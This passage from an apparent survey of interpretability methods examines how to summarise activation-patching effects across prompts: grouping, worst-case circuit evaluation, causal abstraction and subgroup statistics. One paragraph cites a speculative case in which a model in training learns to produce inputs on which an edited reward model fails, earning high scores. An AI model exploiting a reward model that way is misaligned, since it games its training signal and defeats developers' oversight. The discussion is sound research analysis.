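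Later single-prompt work has had more success with temporary changes to activations, which is a different task. In the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green". This changed the probability of the final word only when done at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. Patel and colleagues found that suppressing the features for the intermediate state or country made the right capital less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on prompts the model had initially got wrong.

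Wu and Barez tested whether more faithful circuits are also better for finding features that contribute to gender bias. They took prompts such as "The doctor said that", on which GPT-2 small strongly favours the stereotypical pronoun, and built ten circuits for each. For the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8, they identified gender-related features in the best and worst circuits and set them to zero. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" averaged 0.542 before this change. Zeroing features from the best circuits reduced it by 0.063, and zeroing features from the worst reduced it by 0.011.

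The difference was statistically clear, so NDF carries some information about where to intervene. But even the best circuits removed only about 12% of the bias, and that was on prompts the researchers had selected for having a faithful circuit. They also switched features off during a run and left the weights alone, so the result doesn't overturn what Hase and colleagues found about permanent edits.

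## The case for grouping prompts before averaging

Suppose a researcher patches two attention heads, A and B, in each of two networks. In network 1, each head has an NIE of 1 on every prompt. In network 2, head A has an NIE of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, and head B has an NIE of 0 where head A has 2, and 2 where head A has 0.

| | First half of the prompts | Second half of the prompts | Average |
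|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, head A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network 1, head B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network 2, head A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Network 2, head B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The averages are identical, so any rule that picks components by their average effect gives the same circuit for both networks. But patching head A alone shifts the output by 1 on every prompt in network 1, while in network 2 it shifts the output by 2 on half the prompts and has no effect on the rest. Studying one prompt wouldn't help much, because any single prompt in network 2 shows an effect from only one of the two heads.

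Supporters of grouping conclude that researchers should sort prompts by how the network processes them, then average within each group. In network 2, each group's circuit then contains one head. Researchers can still recover the overall average by weighting each group's average by its size.

Grouping matters more when one group is small. If only 5% of prompts rely on head A, its average effect is 0.1 and head B's is 1.9. A researcher who keeps only the strongest components would probably drop head A, even though it does all the work on 50 of every 1,000 prompts. (Effects of opposite sign can hide even more, because they cancel out.)

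### One circuit for two tasks

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows what can happen when prompts that trigger two different mechanisms are analyzed together. The researchers combined 300 addition prompts with 300 entity-binding prompts, which list the objects in several boxes and then ask what one box contains. They ran EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured the resulting circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from each task.

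| Prompts that produced the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's prompts, so the tasks seem to use different mechanisms. But the mixed circuit does well on both. About 15% of its edges appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

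Nobody would mix these two tasks by accident, so the researchers also looked for differences within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence. One IOI variant has "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out tasks that a model couldn't do. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. A circuit failed on another variant if it was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts would normally explain.

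The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Four of those seven involved IOI, including the switch from names to letters in all three models. The other three involved entity-binding prompts that asked about different boxes in a list of eight. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the third box had a faithfulness of 0.39 on questions about the eighth box, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit.

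The 86 one-way pairs are weaker evidence, because the procedure doesn't always find the best circuit even for the prompts it runs on. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on one IOI variant scored 0.89 on prompts with an extra filler sentence, while the circuit found on the filler prompts themselves scored 0.56. So when a circuit does badly on another variant's prompts, it may be a poor circuit. The threshold for failure also didn't account for chance in which prompts were used to find the circuits. This has a noticeable effect, since circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant had a Jaccard index of only 0.58.

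### Sorting prompts by their edge scores

In practice, a researcher often won't know which variants to compare. The data-driven method therefore tries to find the groups from the network itself:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which edges are in it.
3. Compress each record to 20 numbers.
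4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each prompt in the group whose centre is nearest.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

Grouping prompts worked well in tests on mixtures of tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm was not given the task labels. By comparison, each random group contained a mixture of tasks, and its circuit worked on every task.

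The results within tasks were less consistent. For the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions, the algorithm put nearly all the prompts into groups dominated by one variant. In four of those pairs, and to a lesser extent in a fifth, the circuits from different groups also explained different variants. But random splits showed a similar boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently better than random ones. The method can therefore find large differences between prompts, but there is little evidence yet that it finds subtle ones.

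### Name order in GPT-2 small

Franco and colleagues group prompts by their individual circuits, which they trace with a method called ACC++. It relies on how an attention head decides where to look. The head gives each pair of tokens a score,

x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d is the vector at the token the head is updating, x_s is the vector at the token it may attend to, and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Ω can be split into a set of separate directions, which act as channels between earlier components and the head.

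ACC++ treats each earlier component's output along each of these directions as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their influence on the attention weight, then removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, using values from a single forward pass and no counterfactual prompt. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP's signal, so the circuits are incomplete.

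The distance between two prompts is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their circuits. Two edges count as the same only if they connect the same components through the same direction. Franco and colleagues form clusters by starting with each prompt in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members.

The 3,000 IOI prompts used 15 wordings and two name orders. In the ABBA order, the right answer (A) comes before the giver (B), as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the BABA order, the giver comes first. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording, and Gemma-2-2B's followed neither cleanly. Sorting the prompts by name order in advance would therefore have suited GPT-2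 small but not Pythia-160M.

In GPT-2 small, the most striking difference between the clusters is in head (9,9), which copies the right name to the output. Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each cluster. Head (9,9) appears in both, but the signals that determine what it attends to point in roughly opposite directions. In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and head (9,9) responds to that mark. This can't work in the ABBA order, where the right name comes first, and there the head seems to use more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, and whether the two clusters amount to different mechanisms is a separate question.

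Patching the whole head could easily miss this, because the head may have a large effect in both name orders. The clusters also became clearer as Franco and colleagues described the circuits in more detail, first by their components, then by their edges, and then by the direction each edge uses. A more detailed description can therefore reveal differences between prompts that look alike in a coarser one.

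The data-driven method also roughly separated the two name orders in GPT-2 small, but it put them in the same group in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from BABA prompts was almost as faithful on ABBA prompts (0.55) as the ABBA circuit (0.59). This is consistent with the clusters, since the same edges can carry different signals for different prompts.

Name order makes it harder to group prompts as pairs. In the Anna and Peter example, the clean prompt is ABBA and its counterfactual is BABA, so the two would probably fall into different clusters for GPT-2 small. ACC++ groups only clean prompts, so prompts in the same cluster could still have quite different NIEs if the researcher edits them differently.

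Franco and colleagues also traced only the prompts that each model answered correctly. This hardly matters for GPT-2 small, which seldom gets IOI wrong. In a less accurate model, this restriction could exclude a whole group of prompts on which the model uses a faulty mechanism.

### Components that recur from prompt to prompt

A simpler approach is to find a circuit for each prompt and count how often each component appears. The consensus circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* keep every component that appears in at least a fraction P of the single-prompt circuits. In network 1 from the opening example, both heads are in every circuit, so they pass any threshold. In network 2, each head is in half the circuits, so both pass at P = 50% and neither passes at 75%. Raising P can reveal a mixture that averaging hides, but it doesn't sort the prompts into groups.

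The researchers tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, using 1,000 prompts per task. Each single-prompt circuit consisted of the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score. They built these circuits once from attention heads and whole MLPs, and once from individual MLP neurons. They measured consistency as the share of a typical single-prompt circuit that the consensus circuit covers. They measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy a model lost on a task when they removed that task's circuit with how much it lost when they removed another task's circuit.

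| At P = 50% | Heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are much alike across prompts, both within a task and between tasks. The similarity within a task seems to favour a single average, but removing the addition circuit damages other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits does. In one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. These may do general work that the model needs for any prompt. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but they have so little in common from prompt to prompt that it's hard to see how to group the prompts.

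The level of detail therefore partly determines how many groups a researcher will find. The scoring method matters too. When the researchers replaced EAP-IG with relevance patching, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Prompts that form a group under one method may not form one under the other. The researchers suggest it might be better to define a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs.

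### Different algorithms for different inputs

Grouping can also start from a list of possible algorithms. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The network might add X and Y first, or Y and Z, or all three at once. To test whether a layer holds X + Y, they ran the network on one sum and replaced the part of the layer thought to hold it with that part's value from another sum. If the first sum is 2 + 3 + 4 and the second is 5 + 1 + 7, the output should become 6 + 4 = 10.

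Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. Between those layers, no partial sum passed every test. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let each hypothesis apply to only some of the inputs. For each hypothesis, an algorithm builds the largest set of inputs it can find on which enough replacements succeed. The hypothesis with the largest set is assigned those inputs, and the process repeats with the rest. Any inputs left over go to a trivial hypothesis, which doesn't specify the steps in between.

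This makes it explicit that a researcher can explain more inputs by accepting more failed tests. On a second task with 64 logical expressions, no single hypothesis passed every test on more than about half the inputs, but some pairs of hypotheses did so on 75% or 88%. If the researcher accepted a success rate of 80%, however, one hypothesis was enough for all the inputs, so groups were unnecessary.

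Pîslar and colleagues tested every possible input, so their result doesn't depend on a sample. But the algorithm produces a list of inputs rather than a rule such as "when X is small", and a list can't be extended to a task with too many inputs to test. The groups may also differ only in timing. At layer 7, the network may have finished adding X and Y on some inputs but not on others, even if it follows the same steps on all of them.

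### Groups that the method creates

A clustering algorithm will divide almost any set of prompts into groups, even when there are no real groups. Suppose a head's NIEs follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An algorithm that forms two groups will split the prompts at about the mean, and the groups will have average effects of about 1.4 and 0.6. With 500 prompts in each group, this difference would be overwhelmingly significant in a standard test.

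In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrate the problem by repeatedly drawing 100 points from a single distribution and sorting them into three clusters, using the same merging rule as Franco and colleagues. Standard tests reported differences between the clusters far too often. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) report the same problem for k-means, which the data-driven method uses.

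In a network, the averages of 1.4 and 0.6 would be exact for those 1,000 prompts. But it would be wrong to conclude that there are two kinds of prompt, because the effects vary smoothly from small to large.

Forming the groups on some prompts and measuring the effects on others doesn't solve the problem if the researcher assigns the new prompts to groups by their own effects. Every prompt with an effect above 1 then goes into the first group, and the averages are 1.4 and 0.6 again. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test was still badly wrong when the data were split this way. Their own test calculates how often a difference this large would arise among datasets that produce the same clusters.

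A researcher can avoid the problem by assigning new prompts to groups by something other than the effect, such as name order. If name order makes no difference to the head, both groups will average about 1. The match between the ACC++ clusters and the name orders is therefore better evidence than the clusters alone, because the algorithm wasn't given the name orders and a split based on noise would have been unlikely to reproduce them. The data-driven method's success in separating tasks is convincing for the same reason. But ordinary users' prompts don't come with such labels, and the researchers leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

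The number of groups, K, is also a choice. In the data-driven work, the researchers chose K for the mixtures of tasks with the gap statistic, which compares how compact the groups are with how compact they would be in random data. With four clustering algorithms, the statistic gave from 6 to 12 groups for GPT-2 small and from 7 to 13 for Qwen2.5-7B. For smaller mixtures of two or three variants of one task, it typically gave 10. The researchers therefore set K to the true number of variants in those tests, so the results show what the method can do when the number of groups is already known.

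Groupings can range from one prompt per group to a single group containing every prompt. Splitting 1,000 prompts into ten equal groups makes each group's standard error about three times that of the overall average if the effects vary as much within groups as between them. If the groups reflect real differences in the effects, each group's error may instead be smaller than that of the overall average. In network 2, the effects don't vary within a group, so a few prompts from each group would be enough to estimate its average effect.

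### Subgroups in drug trials

Doctors have argued for decades about whether to analyze groups of patients separately. An average effect may not apply to a particular kind of patient, but anyone who checks enough kinds will find some for whom a drug seems useless. In a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, 804 of those who got aspirin died within a month, compared with 1,016 of those who didn't. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the researchers then divided the patients by star sign and picked out the signs with the least promising results. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it.

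Nobody changed their practice because of that result, but a more plausible subgroup finding can mislead people for years. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of aspirin in 585 patients who had had a brief, stroke-like attack. The results suggested that aspirin didn't help women, though only 179 of the patients were women. US regulators approved aspirin for preventing strokes after such attacks only in men, and didn't extend the approval to women until 1998.

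Reviewers of trials have developed checks for this. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* includes checks on whether the researchers planned the subgroups before seeing the data, tested only a few, and tested the difference between subgroups directly. The last check is easy to overlook. Suppose a head has an average NIE of 0.5 on ABBA prompts and 0.3 on BABA prompts, each with a standard error of 0.2. The difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28, which is not good evidence that the head matters only for ABBA, even though only the ABBA effect is statistically significant.

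Peto also advises doctors to give little weight to subgroup results and rely mainly on the overall result. That makes sense for a drug that probably works much the same way in everyone. It's harder to justify for a network, because the dispute is about whether the network works the same way on every prompt.

Researchers who study networks can also check a suspected subgroup much more quickly. Repeating the aspirin study with enough women would have taken years, whereas a program can generate another 1,000 ABBA and 1,000 BABA prompts in seconds. A researcher could write down in advance which name order should show the larger effect, patch the head on the new prompts, and compare the two averages.

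## The case for requiring a claim to hold on every prompt

A head with a positive average effect on ABBA prompts may still do nothing on some of them, or push the model towards the wrong name. An average over one group or the whole task can hide such prompts if there are few of them. On a stricter view, these prompts refute the claim that the head moves the model towards the right name, because that claim is a general statement, like "this program sorts lists". If a program leaves one list in a hundred out of order, programmers conclude that it has a bug.

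On this view, researchers should state the range of prompts a claim covers, and one failure inside that range counts against the claim. They can apply this standard to networks because they can compute the effect on every prompt they run.

Rare failures can also matter in practice. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example that they describe as speculation. Suppose a developer edits a reward model, a network that scores another model's behaviour during training, to match human values better. If the edit fails on a few unusual inputs, the model in training may learn to produce those inputs because they earn high scores. A failure that was rare in the developer's tests could then become common.

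### Exact and approximate abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the strict view precise by comparing a network with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for a match, then tests whether the two results agree.

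To test this description, a researcher makes the same patch in the algorithm and in the network. Suppose the clean input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In another input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If the researcher patches that result into the algorithm's run on the clean input, both pairs now count as non-matching, and the answer becomes "true". The network should also switch to "true" when the researcher patches the neurons thought to hold the result of the first check. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

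With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 ways to patch one of the checks and 81³ = 531,441 ways to patch both from separate inputs. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network only if the two agree in every case. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that passes all of these tests.

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) require agreement for every input, but only for the interventions that the researcher specifies as allowed. Some interventions make no sense in the simpler description. In the ideal gas law, for instance, it's unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume fixed. They also point out that most scientific models, including that law, are only approximately true, so they developed a graded version of the theory.

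In Geiger and colleagues' graded version, the researcher chooses a measure of how well the two results match, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the matches. One option is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This share is an average, so it again depends on the choice of distribution. Beckers and colleagues use the largest mismatch instead, which needs no distribution.

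Suppose the network and the algorithm agree on 990 of 1,000 interventions. The accuracy is 99%, but the abstraction isn't exact. If the ten failures become five times as common, the accuracy falls to about 95%, while the largest mismatch stays the same. The strict view therefore avoids having to choose weights for prompts, though the researcher still has to decide which prompts to include. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful description for some kinds of input and a looser one for others.

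### Causes that work in every context

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about what it means to say that smoking causes lung cancer. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) begins with a letter from a life insurer, which admits that owning its policy wouldn't make Cartwright live longer, although its policyholders tend to live longer. To exclude such misleading associations, Cartwright requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context, where a context fixes the effect's other causes. Philosophers call this condition contextual unanimity.

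John Dupré objected to contextual unanimity in 1984 and defended the objection in a later reply. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, supposes that smoking makes lung cancer 12 times as likely on average, but that a small minority of people have a constitution that reverses the effect. Under contextual unanimity, "smoking causes lung cancer" would then be false. Since nobody can rule out such a minority, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer. Dupré instead calls something a cause if it raises the probability of the effect in a fair sample, meaning one with the same mix of other causes as the population.

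Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1 on 90% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 10%. Cartwright's condition fails, so she would not call the head a cause of the right answer across all the prompts. Dupré would, because the average effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But if the head lowers the logit difference by 10 on those 10% of prompts, the average is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and on Dupré's account the head works against the right answer. Knowing that a head helps on only 90% of prompts is enough to apply Cartwright's test, but Dupré's test also requires the sizes of the effects.

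Ellery Eells, who defended contextual unanimity against Dupré, would call the head a "mixed" cause overall, positive for the 90% and negative for the 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* concludes that the two sides agree about which factors matter and disagree only about how to use the word "cause". The same is largely true for networks. Both sides can look at the same list of effects, but they disagree about whether a paper may summarise it as "this head supports the right answer".

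Some of the philosophers' arguments apply to networks better than others. Cartwright's insurance example involves confounding, which isn't a problem in patching. Dupré notes that 31 relevant factors would give 2³¹ contexts, or about two billion, which is too many to check in people. This practical objection is also weaker for networks, because a researcher can check every prompt in a small range. An unrestricted range is still too large to check, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

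Dupré also objects that it is arbitrary to treat a factor that reverses an effect so differently from one that merely weakens it, and this objection applies fully. If a head usually has an effect of 2, an effect of −0.1 on one prompt would refute the claim that it always helps, but an effect of 0.1 would not, even though the head contributes almost nothing in either case. A strict researcher therefore needs to specify a minimum effect size as well as a direction.

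### Searching for a circuit's worst inputs

To see how far published circuits fall short in the worst case, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and the docstring circuit in a four-layer model. In the docstring task, the model completes a description of a Python function with the name of its next parameter. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the counterfactual prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's.

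| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest | Mean for matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The last column uses matched pairs like those in the circuits' original tests, where the two prompts had more in common. In IOI, for example, they had the same place and object. Mixing the prompts freely made the mean IOI divergence almost nine times as large, so the choice of counterfactual prompts accounts for much of that divergence. But even among matched pairs, the largest IOI divergence was about 8.8, which is 15 standard deviations above the mean.

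The worst IOI prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this pattern, although at most three of the eight objects in the dataset (a kiss, a necklace and a ring) are romantic. But four of those six pairs use the same clean prompt, and the other four pairs involve a basketball, so the ten cases alone are weak evidence for this explanation.

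In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same counterfactual prompt. In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", a parameter from that prompt that didn't appear in the clean one. The greater-than circuit did much better. Its worst cases combined a late start year such as 1694 with a counterfactual year ending in 01, where the valid answers differ most. Even in those cases, its top answer matched the full model's.

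The reported divergences are hard to reconcile with the predictions listed in the paper. In the tenth-worst IOI case, the full model was nearly certain of "Erica", and the circuit also ranked "Erica" first, with a logit 1.26 above the second-ranked token. That would normally give a divergence of about 1, but the paper reports 13.35. The examples of wrong answers don't depend on this number, but the divergences in the table may not measure what they appear to.

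The search also covered only a random sample of inputs, so it may have missed worse ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed using worst cases to discover more robust circuits, and left this for future work. A more deliberate search could oversample interventions that seem likely to fail, as Asiaee does.

### Prompts that should break the IOI circuit

Researchers can also write prompts on which a circuit should fail. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that appear more than once, and output the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote two prompt variants on which this algorithm should fail. The first inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to" in a prompt about John and Mary going to the store. Both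 names then appear twice, so removing the repeated names leaves nothing to output. In the second, Mary's name appears three times.

They compared the full model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, using the average logit difference.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
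| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did worse on the variants but still favoured the right name. The circuit kept working almost as well as before, and on the second variant its logit difference was more than twice the model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this success to their test, which replaced every path outside the circuit with average activations. In the circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path into the heads that detect repeated names. Once the other paths carry only averages, those heads can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. They mark "John" as the repeated name, later heads suppress that name, and the circuit outputs "Mary". In the full model, one of those later heads divides its attention between "John" and "Mary".

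When the researchers looked for new circuits on the variants, they found all the original heads again, with some extra connections from the added words. The edges overlapped by 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

Under the strict view, the claim that these heads take part in IOI still holds. Two other claims fail on the variants, namely that the circuit behaves like the full model and that the model works by removing repeated names. More prompts from the original templates would not have exposed either failure, because none of them repeats both names. It is fair to defend the circuit by saying that the original claims were only about prompts with one repeated name, but the three-step algorithm contains no such restriction.

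### A circuit borrowed from another prompt

A circuit found on one prompt can also fail on another prompt from the same task. Wu and colleagues give an example from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2. One clean prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other, from a different template, was "The teachers the parent". They found a circuit for each prompt, then tested each circuit on the other prompt. They used the usual score for this task, where a negative value means the model favours the wrong verbs.

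| Clean prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| Teachers and parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues report that the teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit made the model favour the wrong verbs over the right ones on the teachers prompt. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared few of them (Jaccard index 0.13).

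This doesn't quite follow from the numbers. Every edge outside the circuit took its value from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite kind of verb. A circuit that did nothing would therefore score b′, the full model's score on that prompt, which is probably negative. Wu and colleagues don't report b′. If it was −0.224, the borrowed circuit had a faithfulness of 0, so it neither helped nor hurt. If b′ was −0.10, faithfulness was (−0.224 + 0.10) / (0.120 + 0.10) = −0.56, which would be a real reversal.

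They also say that the patch should encourage plural verbs, although "the parent" needs a singular one. In either case, the senators circuit doesn't carry out subject-verb agreement on every prompt. But this is one chosen pair, so it doesn't show how often circuits fail in this way.

### Which failures should count

Some of a circuit's worst inputs may not be examples of the behaviour being studied. One of the ten worst IOI pairs used a counterfactual prompt in which "Joseph and Joseph went to the garden", because the program had picked the same name twice. A researcher can reasonably exclude such prompts with a rule that all names must differ, preferably one written before seeing the results. But if the researcher instead excludes every prompt on which the circuit fails, no result can count against the claim. Dupré warned of a similar problem with contextual unanimity, since the only way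 to specify the population in which a cause works might be to list its members.

An extreme score can also result from how faithfulness is calculated. In one subject-verb template, Wu and colleagues found a prompt whose faithfulness was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, although most prompts in the template scored well. The extreme scores usually came from prompts where the measure's denominator was near zero, the problem that led Wu and Barez to replace the measure. The gap between the circuit's output and the model's tended to be smaller on those prompts. A search for the worst faithfulness score will therefore often find prompts on which the model hardly responds to the edit.

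The largest score also grows with the length of the search. Suppose a circuit's divergences follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report for IOI, 5.15 and 1.70. The largest of 100 independent scores would average about 9.4, the largest of 1,000 about 10.7, and the largest of a million about 13.4. A circuit could look worse than another only because someone tested it more thoroughly.

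A random sample can't show that a claim holds on every prompt, however large the sample is. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If a model handles a million such prompts a day, the claim could still fail on up to about 1,000 of them. When the set of possible prompts is small, the researcher can test them all, as Pîslar and colleagues did for sums of three numbers.

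For a larger range of prompts, stating the range and reporting a high percentile of the scores is a workable compromise. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts this takes. The chance that 59 independent prompts all score below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the largest of the 59 scores is an upper bound on that percentile with 95% confidence. This bound may be far too high, and about 1,300 prompts give a tighter one.

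A researcher could then claim, for example, that the circuit's divergence is below 2 on at least 95% of prompts from 15 specified templates, with counterfactuals that change only the names. Other researchers could refute that claim by drawing new prompts from the same templates, but they would need more than one bad prompt. The remaining 5% could still include every prompt about a kiss, so the researcher should also publish the prompts on which the circuit did worst.

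## How the choice of summary changes the reported effect

Two researchers who patch the same head on the same prompts can report different effects if they combine the per-prompt effects into one number in different ways. Supporters of averaging usually take a mean, but means of differences, ratios and absolute values can differ several-fold and rank heads differently. Researchers who explain one prompt at a time avoid most of these choices, but they still have to decide what to divide an effect by.

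### The gender-bias study

Vig and colleagues filled 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] cried because", with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts. Their outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1 = 92.6.

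For stereotypically male professions such as "doctor", the edit changed the word to "woman". The average total effects exclude words that are male or female by definition, such as "nun" and "policeman". A separate gender-neutral edit changed the profession to "person", and the probability of "they" was tracked.

| Model | Parameters | Average total effect | Average with the gender-neutral edit |
|---|---|---|---|
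| GPT-2 small with random weights | 117 million | 0.12 | not given |
| Distilled GPT-2 | 82 million | 130.86 | 8.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 112.28 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 115.95 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 96.86 | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 225.22 | not given |

The effect clearly comes from training, since the random model shows almost none, but the sizes are harder to interpret. Vig and colleagues attribute the smaller, steadier gender-neutral effects mostly to the low, consistent probability of "they" before the edit. In the distilled model, that probability ranged from 0.2% to 4.2% across professions, compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he". But a proportional effect depends on relative differences, and those ranges are not very different in relative terms, at about 21-fold and 29-fold. Perhaps "person" raises the probability of "they" much less than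 "man" raises that of "he".

The separate averages for female and male professions are also hard to reconcile with the list of professions. For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues report an average effect of 129.36 for stereotypically female professions and 15.16 for stereotypically male ones, and suggest that the female professions are more strongly stereotyped. These figures give the overall average of 112.28 only if about 85% of the prompts are about female professions, but the list has 26 female and 122 male professions, not counting neutral ones and those that are gendered by definition. The two labels may have been swapped. That would make sense if GPT-2 prefers "he" even for mildly female professions such as "poet", because the starting ratio would then be high and the proportional effect small.

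### Ratios with small baselines

Suppose a second prompt's ratio goes from 0.9 to 2.7, a proportional effect of 2. The table shows three ways of summarising this prompt and the nurse prompt together, first with the original ratios and then with the nurse prompt's starting ratio halved.

| Summary | Nurse prompt starts at 0.14 | Nurse prompt starts at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two proportional effects | 47 | 94 |
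| Mean ratio after the edit divided by mean ratio before, minus 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Geometric mean of the two factors, minus 1 | 16 | 23 |

A change of 0.07 in one baseline doubles the mean of the proportional effects. The ratio of means barely changes, because it weights each prompt's proportional effect by its baseline. At a baseline of 0.14, the nurse prompt gets 13% of the weight, compared with half in the mean of the proportional effects. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two factors (93.6 and 3), so a small baseline still matters but has less influence than it does in the mean of the proportional effects.

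Proportional effects are also asymmetric. If an edit multiplies the ratio by 10 on one prompt and divides it by 10 on another, the effects are +9 and −0.9, with a mean of about 4, while the logarithms of the two factors average zero. Vig and colleagues took logarithms when they compared the total effects with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, and found correlations of 0.35 to 0.45.

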